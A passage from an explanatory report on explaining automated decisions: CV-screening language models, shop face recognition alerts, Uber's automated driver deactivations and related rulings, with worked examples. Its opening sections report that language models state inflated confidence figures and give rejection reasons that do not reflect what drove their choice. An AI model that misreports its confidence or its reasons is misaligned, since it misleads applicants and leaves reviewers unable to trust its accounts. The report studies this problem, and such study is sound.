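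ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score on 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best at judging its own accuracy, and several did worse than a random baseline. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence does rise with accuracy, but that overconfidence grows as tasks get harder. Ordinary chat models also gave a multiple of 5 per cent in 91.4 per cent of cases, so a figure such as "85 per cent" suggests more precision than it has. In the worst results, from *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that answered only 16 to 29 per cent of hard questions correctly stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

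*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states, so a lack of information does not fully explain the problem.

These tests used questions with known answers. A claim that a candidate is an "85 per cent match" is harder to check, because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A recruiter should not tell an applicant that this number is the chance that the recommendation was right.

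### Changing one fact and running it again

Staff can test a recommendation without access to the model's internals. In an invented case, Emeka Obi applies to be a stock planner at a warehouse in Leeds. The software recommends against interviewing him, and the stated reason is "limited experience of stock-control software". Hannah, the recruiter, notices a 14-month gap in his employment and wonders whether the gap was the real cause.

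She uses the same model version, settings, instructions and job description as before, because Karvonen and Marks found gaps with realistic requests that they had missed with simple ones. She starts a new session for each run so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. She runs the original CV 20 times, then makes one change at a time and runs each new version 20 times.

| Version of the CV | Interview recommended, out of 20 | Most common reason in the rejections |
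|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | Stock-control software (12 of 14) |
| Different name | 7 | Stock-control software (11 of 13) |
| Unrelated line about a first-aid course | 7 | Stock-control software (11 of 13) |
| Software experience added | 8 | Has not led a team (9 of 12) |
| Employment gap filled | **16** | Stock-control software (3 of 4) |

The stated reason explains little. Once the CV included the software experience, a new objection replaced the old one and the number of interviews rose by only two. If the change had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four. Only one of the 14 original rejections mentioned the gap in the CV, but filling it raised the number of interviews from 6 to 16. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about four times in 1,000.

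The first-aid line is a control. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found that even an irrelevant sentence could change a model's choice, and that the effect depended on where the sentence was placed. Without a control, Hannah might attribute a change to the software experience when any extra line would have caused it.

Repeated runs are useful only if the model's answers vary. If the supplier has turned the randomness off, all 20 runs may return the same answer. Hannah would then need to make the change in many different CVs.

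The check also can't show that the software treats groups fairly. Hannah tested one CV, and running it 20 times still tests only one applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that a basic test of 200 matched pairs has a good chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points, and that detecting a gap of about 3 points takes 1,600 pairs. This assumes that a fifth of the pairs flip, and testing many signals at once requires more pairs. The near-identical results under a different name therefore don't rule out an effect of names, and Obi's university or a club membership might carry the same signal.

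A change can also alter more than Hannah intends. A new name may suggest a different sex, religion or age as well as ethnicity. To fill the employment gap she has to invent a job, which adds experience, so she should also try extending the dates of an existing job. Two facts may matter only in combination, and changing one at a time would miss this. If the supplier has updated the model since Obi applied, her results apply to the new version. Even a clear result shows only what changes the recommendation, so Hannah still has to decide whether an employment gap is a fair reason to reject a stock planner.

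### Using the reasons to find mistakes

The written reasons are still worth keeping because they contain claims a reviewer can check. If the stated reason is that Obi has no forklift licence, but his CV lists one, Hannah can see the mistake in seconds, whereas with only a score of 41 she would not know where to look.

Rastogi's experiment gives some support to this view. He asked small models to choose between candidate answers to questions about films and people, and to name something missing from a profile they had rejected. When the models named a specific fact, it was already in the profile about 32 per cent of the time. In the first part of his largest run, adding the missing fact changed the models' choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, so the stated reason had some connection with the choice. This effect did not recur with three other models, and the error rate may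 be different for CVs.

A reviewer can therefore check each claim in the paragraph against the CV. Correcting a false claim and running the application again may reverse a rejection. Even if every claim is true, as Todd Baker's military background was, the cause is still unknown. A persuasive paragraph may also make a reviewer less likely to disagree. A European Commission experiment tested whether people correct biased recommendations in hiring and lending.

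### What the recruiter can tell the applicant

Hannah can vouch for what she did herself. Suppose she reads Obi's application, disregards the employment gap and still decides against an interview. She could write:

"Software compared your CV with the job description and recommended against an interview. I then read your CV and covering letter myself and assessed them against the three requirements in the advert. You met two, but I could not find any experience of planning stock for more than one site, which this job needs. When I tested the software by filling the gap in your employment, its recommendation changed, so I did not rely on it. If I have missed something, you can write to Priya Shah by 14 May. She will read your application again and can offer you an interview."

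Obi can see from this which documents Hannah read, which criteria she applied and what she checked. He also has a specific point to dispute if he did once plan stock for two sites. The letter is more reliable if Hannah makes her notes before she sees the recommendation, because otherwise she can't be sure how much it influenced her.

She should list every requirement she found unmet, because fixing one may not be enough, as with the loan applicant's card balance. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family refused public housing because it had too many assets and already owned a suitable home. A language model's explanation mentioned the assets but not the home. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals like this. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37 per cent left out something the person would have to change to reverse the decision.

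If nobody read Obi's application, Hannah cannot send this letter, and pasting in the software's paragraph would give him a reason that nobody has verified. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and a generated paragraph is poor evidence of what that procedure was. A truthful letter would say that software recommended the rejection, no person assessed the application, and the employer does not know which details caused the result. An employer that does not want to send that letter needs to have someone read the application first.

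## Face recognition in shops: explaining how likely an alert is to be wrong

Hannah had time to run versions of Emeka Obi's CV 100 times before she wrote to him, but a shop employee who gets a face recognition alert may have only a minute or two, because the customer is already in the shop. The alert usually shows two photographs as a possible match, with no written reasons.

To use face recognition, a retailer first makes a watchlist, a set of photographs of people it suspects of theft or violence. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British group that campaigns against the technology, describes what happens next. A camera at the entrance films everyone who comes in, and software converts each face into a template, a numerical description of its features. The software compares this with templates of the faces on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold set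 in advance, staff get an alert.

### What Rite Aid told its staff

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops from at least October 2012 to July 2020, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

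In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid put at least tens of thousands of people on its watchlist and trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the photographs were poor, including blurry stills from security cameras. Rite Aid generally kept them indefinitely.

When the software found a match, an employee's phone showed the watchlist photograph, the new one and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the customer to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alert generally left out the score, so the employee could not tell a match that had barely passed the threshold from a much closer one.

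Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was accurate, but gave them little help judging whether it was. Its policy called for one to two hours of training, and it rarely checked that anyone had received it. The training materials covered how to use the app, but included little or nothing about false matches. Nobody taught employees how to compare two faces. They were supposed to call out the person's name before asking them to leave, but most entries on the list had no name. One supplier's alerts included a warning that the match was only "PROBABLE" and advice to use discretion, but discretion is hard to exercise without knowing what usually goes wrong.

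Rite Aid could have seen the problem in its own records. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx, in New York, added a photograph to its list that produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of those alerts, always "Bad Match", but Rite Aid left the photograph on the list. Employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all the company's alerts from December 2019 to July 2020, so it had no reliable error rate to give a customer.

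The FTC alleged that Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, employees called the police about a Black woman after an alert whose watchlist photograph they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Low-scoring alerts were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal that it used face recognition, so they could not honestly explain to a customer why they had approached her.

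Rite Aid agreed in the settlement to stop using face recognition for five years, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. If it later wanted to use such systems, it had to set up a monitoring programme that included accuracy testing and staff training. The FTC order also required Rite Aid to post clear notices, tell people when it put them on a watchlist or acted against them because of an alert, and investigate complaints and answer them in writing.

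### Nineteen alerts

Suppose 100,000 people visit a shop and 10 of them are on its watchlist. The software correctly flags 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other 99,990 visitors, which is about 10 people. Staff therefore get about 19 alerts, of which about 10 are wrong, so an alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Like Doyle at the letting agency, a customer who has been flagged needs to know how often the flags are right. The software's overall accuracy doesn't show this. A supplier could truthfully call the software 99.99 per cent accurate, because it is wrong about only 11 people in 100,000, wrongly flagging 10 and missing one. But a camera that was switched off would also be 99.99 per cent accurate, because it would miss 10 people and wrongly flag nobody. The figure is high because almost every visitor is an ordinary customer whom the software correctly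 ignores.

How likely an alert is to be wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the share of visitors who are actually on the list. In the table, the software stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Visitors on the list, out of 100,000 | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 10 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

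This helps explain the Bronx photograph. Someone who steals from a shop in the Bronx is unlikely to walk into one in Los Angeles, so almost any alert for that person there will be wrong, even if the software is good. A longer list also gives the software more faces to confuse with each visitor's. A retailer that shares its list among distant shops can therefore get many more false alerts while catching few extra thieves.

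### Foodstuffs: why a score of 90 is not a 90 per cent chance

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tried face recognition in 25 shops from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The *FRT Inquiry* (2025) by New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner examined the trial. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

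If every confirmed alert was correct and the other 534 were mistakes, the software wrongly flagged about one scan in 420,000. That error rate is far lower than in the invented example above, but staff still did not confirm 31 per cent of the alerts.

The trial also shows why staff should not read a similarity score as a probability. Foodstuffs originally set its threshold at 90 per cent. The regulator recommended 92.5, and the company now uses 93, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Foodstuffs calls the threshold an "accuracy level", while the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* calls it a likelihood. Either description could lead staff to think that at least nine in ten alerts are right. Every alert in the trial scored 90 or more, but staff confirmed only 69 per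 cent of them.

A similarity score measures how alike two templates are on the supplier's scale. The threshold is the score at which the retailer has chosen to alert staff. An employee can't tell from the score alone how likely it is that the customer is the person on the list, because that also depends on the base rate and on how often strangers score that high.

Raising the threshold usually makes an alert more likely to be right, but the software then misses more people. In the invented shop, a higher threshold might cut the wrong alerts from 10 to 2 and the right ones from 9 to 7. About 78 per cent of alerts would then be right, but the software would miss three people on the list. The retailer has to decide which mistake is worse, and its staff should know what it decided.

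Foodstuffs also required two trained employees to verify each match before anyone acted. Even so, staff wrongly approached nine people and asked two of them to leave, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025). Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* reports that staff spoke to only about half of the people flagged, so the true number of mistakes may be higher. An innocent customer whom staff only watched would have had no reason to correct them.

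A second check is less useful if the second employee knows the first one's opinion, or if both expect the software to be right. The photographs can also mislead both employees. The NZ Council for Civil Liberties' *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* cites the regulator's finding that failing to check for low-quality watchlist images contributed to one serious misidentification. A retailer would have to test employees with staged alerts to find out how often they catch a false match.

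The regulator concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, because the safeguards reduced the intrusion on privacy from a high level to an acceptable one. Each supermarket kept its own watchlist, and staff could not add anyone under 18. The system deleted almost all scans within a minute. But the regulator was not fully confident that the software was free of bias, including against Māori and Pacific people, because it came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population. The regulator therefore insisted on human checks.

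### How Danielle Horan cleared her name

The face on the watchlist was Danielle Horan's, so a human check of the two photographs would not have helped her. On 24 May 2025 the manager of a Home Bargains shop in Salford, in north-west England, told her to leave. According to the BBC's *Facial recognition error sees woman accused of theft*, he gave her no explanation at first, then advised her to contact Facewatch, the company that supplies the system. Her messages to Facewatch and Home Bargains did not resolve the problem. On 4 June, staff at another branch surrounded her and told her to leave, this time in front of her 81-year-old mother.

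Horan learned only after repeated emails that someone had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll on 8 May. She checked her bank account and found she had paid. Facewatch eventually told her that a review had shown she stole nothing. It said it relied on information from shops and had suspended the branches involved from the system.

Horan could check the accusation against her own records once she knew the date and the item, but it took her weeks to get those details. An employee with access to the watchlist entry could have told her both on 24 May, and the shop could have looked for the sale in its till records. Foodstuffs' current procedure could cause a similar delay. Anyone who wants to come off its watchlist must give the date and time of the incident and say what happened, but people listed by mistake may not know these details. They can first ask the supermarket for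 the information it holds about them.

Staff can also approach the wrong customer after a correct alert. In January 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London ordered Warren Rajah to leave. The BBC's *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender* reports his account that an employee looked from her phone to him and nodded to her colleagues. When he asked why he had to leave, they pointed to a poster and told him to contact Facewatch. Facewatch confirmed that he was not on its database and referred him back to Sainsbury's, which apologised.

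Facewatch advertises 99.98 per cent accuracy. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that this figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but not what shop staff do after an alert. The figure therefore excludes Rajah's case. Horan's case would not count as a matching error either, because her match was correct. Staff need to check whether the photographs match, whether there was good evidence for putting that person on the list, and whether the customer in front of them is the one in the new photograph.

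Sainsbury's also blamed human error in August 2026, when managers at another London branch refused to serve Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter waiting at the checkout. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* reported in October 2026 that wrongly flagged shoppers still had no clear route to redress. A retailer can shorten their search for redress by making the shop responsible for every complaint, including any contact with the supplier.

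### What retailers gain

British shops suffer almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 violent incidents against staff a year, according to an industry estimate cited in the ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026). Foodstuffs attributes 47 per cent of the crime its supermarkets recorded from 2023 to 2025 to repeat offenders. Without face recognition, the company relied on security guards to remember these people, but guards forget faces, change shifts and leave. Guards also mistake one customer for another, and a shop without the software may never count those errors.

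The best evidence that the technology works comes from the New Zealand trial. The independent evaluator estimated that face recognition reduced serious harm by 16 per cent and prevented about 115 serious incidents, including assaults. There were nine known mistaken approaches, so roughly 13 incidents were prevented for each known mistake. This ratio is rough because the number of incidents prevented is an estimate and the count of mistakes may be too low. The NZ Council for Civil Liberties also published criticism that the shops without face recognition supplied less data as the trial went on, which made the effect harder to measure.

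Sainsbury's reports a larger benefit, a 46 per cent fall in recorded theft and antisocial behaviour during early trials in two shops, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*. The retailer's own count does not show how much recorded incidents would have changed without the cameras.

An assault on a cashier is usually worse than an embarrassing conversation in an aisle, but the customer harmed by a mistake has not agreed to that risk, and the harm can go beyond embarrassment. At Rite Aid, it could mean leaving without prescribed medicine. The number of people affected also matters. Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts in the first half of 2026. If staff acted against the wrong person after only 1 per cent of them, they would wrong almost 3,000 people in six months.

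The retailers' case is therefore strongest for a short, local list of people with a record of violence whom staff have good reason to expect back. It is much weaker for sharing an accusation about £10 of toilet roll with several shops.

### What the employee can say

Suppose two employees check each of the 19 alerts in the invented shop. They reject 8 of the 10 wrong alerts and accept all 9 right ones, so they approach 11 people, 2 of whom are innocent. The shop needs to record both error rates. Employees should remember before checking an alert that 10 in 19 are wrong, but the rate to give a customer afterwards is 2 wrong approaches in 11.

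Before acting, the employee who receives the alert could say to her colleague:

"The system has found someone who looks like a person on our list. Ten of our last 19 alerts were wrong. Could you compare the photos and decide for yourself before I tell you what I think?"

If either of them has doubts, they should leave the customer to shop. If they agree, and the entry gives a sound reason for the ban, the employee could take the customer aside:

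"Our camera system matched you with someone we've asked not to come in. It makes mistakes, so I'd like to check first. Has anyone here ever asked you not to come back?"

The customer may well reply that she has done nothing wrong and ask how the employee can be sure. The employee could answer:

"I can't be sure. The software found your face similar to a photo from 8 May, and two of us thought so too. We've been wrong about two of the last 11 people we approached. According to the entry, the person left without paying for toilet roll. If you were here that day, a receipt or bank record could help, and we can check our tills. Our manager, Rosa Lim, can look at the footage now and remove the entry if it's wrong. I'll write down her number and the alert reference. You don't need to contact the software company."

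The employee should not say that the system "identified" the customer or that the customer is "a 93 per cent match". If the shop has never recorded its mistakes, the employee should say that she doesn't know the error rate rather than quote the supplier's accuracy figure.

This conversation is unsuitable if the entry warns of violence. The employee may then need to keep her distance and call security or the police, but she should still tell them the match is uncertain: "Our software flagged a possible match with a man who assaulted a colleague in March. We haven't confirmed that it's him." Otherwise, the officers may arrive believing that the shop has recognised him.

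## Uber's driver suspensions: whether a person decided

A shop employee who gets a face recognition alert can choose not to act on it, but some drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber had nobody making that kind of choice in their cases. Drivers find passengers through an account on Uber's app, and they earn nothing from the company while it has the account switched off, which Uber calls deactivation. A temporary deactivation works like a suspension, and a permanent one works like a dismissal.

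The Dutch data protection authority found that software deactivated some Uber drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without anyone looking at the case. Uber replies that people reviewed the permanent deactivations. Courts had already considered a similar claim from Uber, but it concerned different drivers and a different kind of deactivation.

### Two routes to Amsterdam

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered deactivations, the information Uber gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation.

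The AP dealt with the other two subjects first. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. One reason for the smaller fine was that Uber offered drivers its guidance notes only in English, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023).

Meanwhile, another group of drivers had gone to court in Amsterdam with the help of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Uber had accused four of them of fraud and closed their accounts. It told the court that software only detected possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that the court accepted Uber's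 description in 2021 and found meaningful human involvement.

A month later the same court ruled the other way for six other drivers. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* describes one of them, Abdifatah Abdalla, a London driver whom Uber accused of sharing his account. He said Uber gave him no evidence. The court told Uber to restore the accounts within one week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But the court gave this default judgment without hearing a defence from Uber, so it is weak evidence of what Uber's reviewers did.

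### What the appeal court found

The four drivers who had lost appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of them. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that internal protocols then required two employees on the risk team to look beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

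Uber had told all four drivers that its decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts. Only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done. The other three drivers knew that Uber thought they had committed fraud, but not which trips or actions it meant, so they had nothing specific to answer.

The court found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions about these three drivers. It also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that Uber did not show the team's role to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

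The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and that made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber described the same two-person procedure in all four cases, so the procedure alone did not decide the outcome. The court found that Uber, which held the records, had not shown that opening the files made any difference. It did not establish that nobody in Kraków opened them. An interview is one way to show that human review made a difference. A reviewer could also clear a driver by checking a GPS trace against a road closure, but an interview leaves evidence outside the software and gives the driver a chance to mention the closure.

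The rule that two employees must agree protects innocent drivers less if the second reviewer tends to follow the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the flags against innocent drivers. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm 4 per cent of these flags. If the second reviewer always follows the first, the figure stays at 20 per cent, the same as with one reviewer.

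### Explaining the software as well as the review

The three drivers also won the right to know how the software had reached its result. The court issued two other judgments that day, one on Uber and one on Ola, another ride-hailing company. They concerned systems that matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated each driver's "fraud probability score". In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three judgments, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and the general weight of each. They had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision.

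Both companies argued that this would reveal trade secrets, and Uber added that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. The court accepted that a company may withhold some details but ruled that it may not withhold everything. The CJEU reached a similar conclusion two years later in the case about CK's phone contract.

Metikoš criticises the court's holding that this right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had granted one in 2020 where the decision was not fully automated, and he prefers that reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. One driver's interview, for example, counted as human involvement, and that driver's claim to an explanation of the software failed.

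The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that the penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day. ADCU supported the drivers, so its account is partisan, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* also records the appeal ruling against Uber.

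ADCU reports that Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review, but nothing about the factors or logic in the automated part. A company can make this mistake in good faith if its staff know their own procedure but not how the software works. A driver needs an explanation of both parts. If she is told only that two specialists reviewed her account, she won't know, for example, that the software counted three long routes against her.

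### The fine of August 2026

The AP decided the remaining part of the French complaint on 17 August 2026 and published its decision four days later. It fined Uber €824.99 million, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far.

Uber deactivated drivers in this case for suspected fraud or for a low average rating from passengers. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives examples of suspected fraud, such as drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare or to accept trips they did not mean to complete. The software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. A low rating could lead to a temporary or permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber for as long as the deactivation lasted.

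CNIL, which worked with the AP on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. This goes further than the appeal court's finding, as the table shows.

| Deactivation | Examined by | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, for alleged fraud, three drivers | Court of Appeal, 2023 | Uber claimed a two-person review but did not show that it was more than symbolic |
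| Permanent, for alleged fraud, one driver | Court of Appeal, 2023 | An interview made real involvement plausible |
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | AP, 2026 | None |
| Temporary or permanent, for low ratings | AP, 2026 | None, though Uber disputes this for permanent deactivations |

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the AP did not consider a deactivation notice enough to meet Uber's duty to inform them. The AP accepts that Uber has since stopped the practices that led to the fine.

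A person reviewing a driver's low average could consider the reasons for individual ratings. Suppose a company deactivates drivers whose average over their last 100 trips falls below 4.60 out of 5. One driver averages 4.59, so the software closes her account. One of her 100 ratings is a single star with the comment "app charged me twice". Without it, her average would be 4.63. The software calculated correctly, but anyone who read the comment would see that the passenger was complaining about the company.

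### Uber's reply

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, so the decision is not final. It is also contesting the €10 million and €290 million fines, according to PPC Land. Courts and regulators have often reduced or reversed large GDPR fines on appeal.

Sterling reports that Uber's defence differs for the two triggers. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently closed an account for this reason without human review. The AP's findings on fraud, as CNIL summarises them, concern only temporary deactivations, so they do not contradict Uber's account. The appeal court's ruling casts doubt on it, because Uber said the same about the three drivers who won.

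The AP says that software sometimes permanently closed the accounts of drivers with low ratings, while Uber says it never automated a permanent deactivation. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports instead that Uber "no longer" automates permanent deactivations, which would imply that it once did. DutchNews is quoting Uber's statement to Reuters, so Sterling's version is probably closer to what the company said. Uber's internal records of who closed each account, and when, could settle the question on appeal.

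Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, because it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out four of the five years and everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of that, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

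None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### Suspending first and checking later

Uber now says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. But if a person reviews the suspension only after the software has blocked the account, the driver has already lost income.

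The delay can cost a driver more than the suspected fraud was worth. Suppose a driver earns €110 a day after costs. The software flags three of her detours as unnecessary, each of which added €4 to the fare, and blocks her account. An employee clears her three days later, by which time she has lost €330 in earnings. The company could have withheld the disputed €12 and let her keep driving while somebody checked.

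The best argument for blocking drivers before reviewing their cases is that some could cause harm in the meantime. If a passenger reports an assault, the company should not send that driver another passenger while the report awaits review. A driver who repeatedly accepts trips and abandons them also leaves people stranded. But these reasons don't apply to a low average rating, which builds up over many trips, and they apply only weakly to a few euros of extra fare. When a company needs to act at once, an employee on duty can approve the block and promise the driver a fuller review within hours.

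### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who find work through a digital platform. Its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account. This includes brief suspensions, so Uber could not rely on the argument that its suspensions were short.

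Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the power to override automated decisions. A platform may not dismiss or punish them for using that authority.

Article 11 gives the worker a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. This wording avoids the problem that Metikoš identified, because a driver keeps the right even if an employee was involved in the decision. If the decision restricts, suspends or ends the account, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect. It must also provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and the reasons with the worker.

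The contact person needs the competence, training and authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but the article does not expressly require that they be able to restore the account. A platform could therefore appoint someone who can explain suspensions but not lift them. It would do better to give the contact person the power to restore accounts, or direct access to a colleague who has it.

Workers can ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay and within two weeks, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

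If the platform used the full two weeks, Martin would lose €1,540, assuming she would have worked every day at €110 a day. Restoring her account would not give her back that income, so she could argue that this part of the harm cannot be corrected and that the platform owes her compensation. Some self-employed drivers may not be able to use Article 11 at all, because it excludes people who count as business users under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaints procedure.

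Workers generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. The deadline for this directive is 2 December 2026, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reported that countries were still working on their laws in late August. Until a driver's country has passed its law, the GDPR remains the main basis for a claim of this kind.

### What would prove that a person decided

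Uber lost the appeal over three drivers because it described a general procedure and could not show what its employees had done in those cases. A National Law Review commentary on the 2026 fine advises businesses to document any human review. According to PPC Land's summary of the AP's 2025 draft guidance, reviewers must have the authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it.

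For Martin, a useful record might read:

"The software flagged three trips on 2 March. Inès Robert opened the file at 10.05 on 3 March, while the account was still active. She looked at the GPS traces, the roadworks notices and Ms Martin's reply. Two of the detours followed a signed diversion. Ms Martin could not explain the third, which added €4. Ms Robert refunded the passenger and left the account active. She closed the case at 10.31 and did not need anyone's approval."

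The record should name Robert rather than "the risk team" so that a court can ask her what she did. If two people must agree, the record should show each person's reasons separately, and the second reviewer should write theirs before seeing the first reviewer's. A company that worries about angry drivers contacting its staff can give the driver a reference number and give the name only to a regulator or court.

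The record should also list the documents that Robert opened, including at least some that the software did not use. Mark at the letting agency had Doyle's bank statements in the same file, so a list of the documents available to him would have looked thorough. Even a log of opened documents does not prove that anyone read them. Robert's remark about the signed diversion is better evidence, because he could not have made it from the fraud flag alone.

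She spent 26 minutes on the case. At that speed, she could review about 17 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. If the company's logs show that she closed 180 cases that day, she averaged two and a half minutes on each, and the company would have to explain how she had time to compare GPS traces with roadworks notices. A short review can be adequate, because some flags are easy to dismiss. But if a company permanently closes accounts after two-minute reviews, a court is likely to doubt that anyone considered the cases.

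It is harder to show from one driver's file that the reviewer had the power to restore the account, especially when she agreed with the software. A job description that grants this power is some evidence. Stronger evidence is that her own login can reactivate accounts, and that she has reactivated other drivers without a manager reversing her decisions or marking her down for them. If every restoration needs a manager's signature, the manager has the authority, and the company has to show what the manager read.

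An explanation that the company writes after a driver sues may be honest, but it could also be a reconstruction, so the system should store the reviewer's notes with a timestamp that nobody can edit. The notes must predate the deactivation, or they are evidence only of a later review.

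## British employers' hiring scores: recommendations that became decisions

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 British employers voluntarily described their human review of hiring decisions to the ICO for an inquiry into automated hiring. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions. The regulator concluded in *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

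The ICO studied employers' procedures rather than the results, so its findings can't show how many good candidates missed out. The inquiry was not an audit, and the ICO named no employers. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than others.

### Scores for people nobody had met

Employers mostly used the tools before anyone had spoken to the candidate, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. They used them for vacancies that attract many applicants, and for graduate and early-career posts, where a CV may contain little useful information. The software scored CVs, written answers, games, psychometric tests and interview transcripts. Some tools predicted candidates' personality type from their language and tone in video interviews. One company receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 places, and tests everyone who meets the basic requirements for the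 personality traits it wants.

Employers also asked yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether a candidate has the right to work in the UK. These questions only apply a fixed rule, so the ICO does not count the outcome as a decision. But it considers a fit score to be profiling, because the software infers something about the candidate, such as their adaptability.

Employers told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went through. They argued that this was meaningful human involvement, and for the candidates managers chose, it often was. But employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers. Managers and psychologists also helped design some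 of the scoring, but the ICO does not accept this alone as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any candidate applies.

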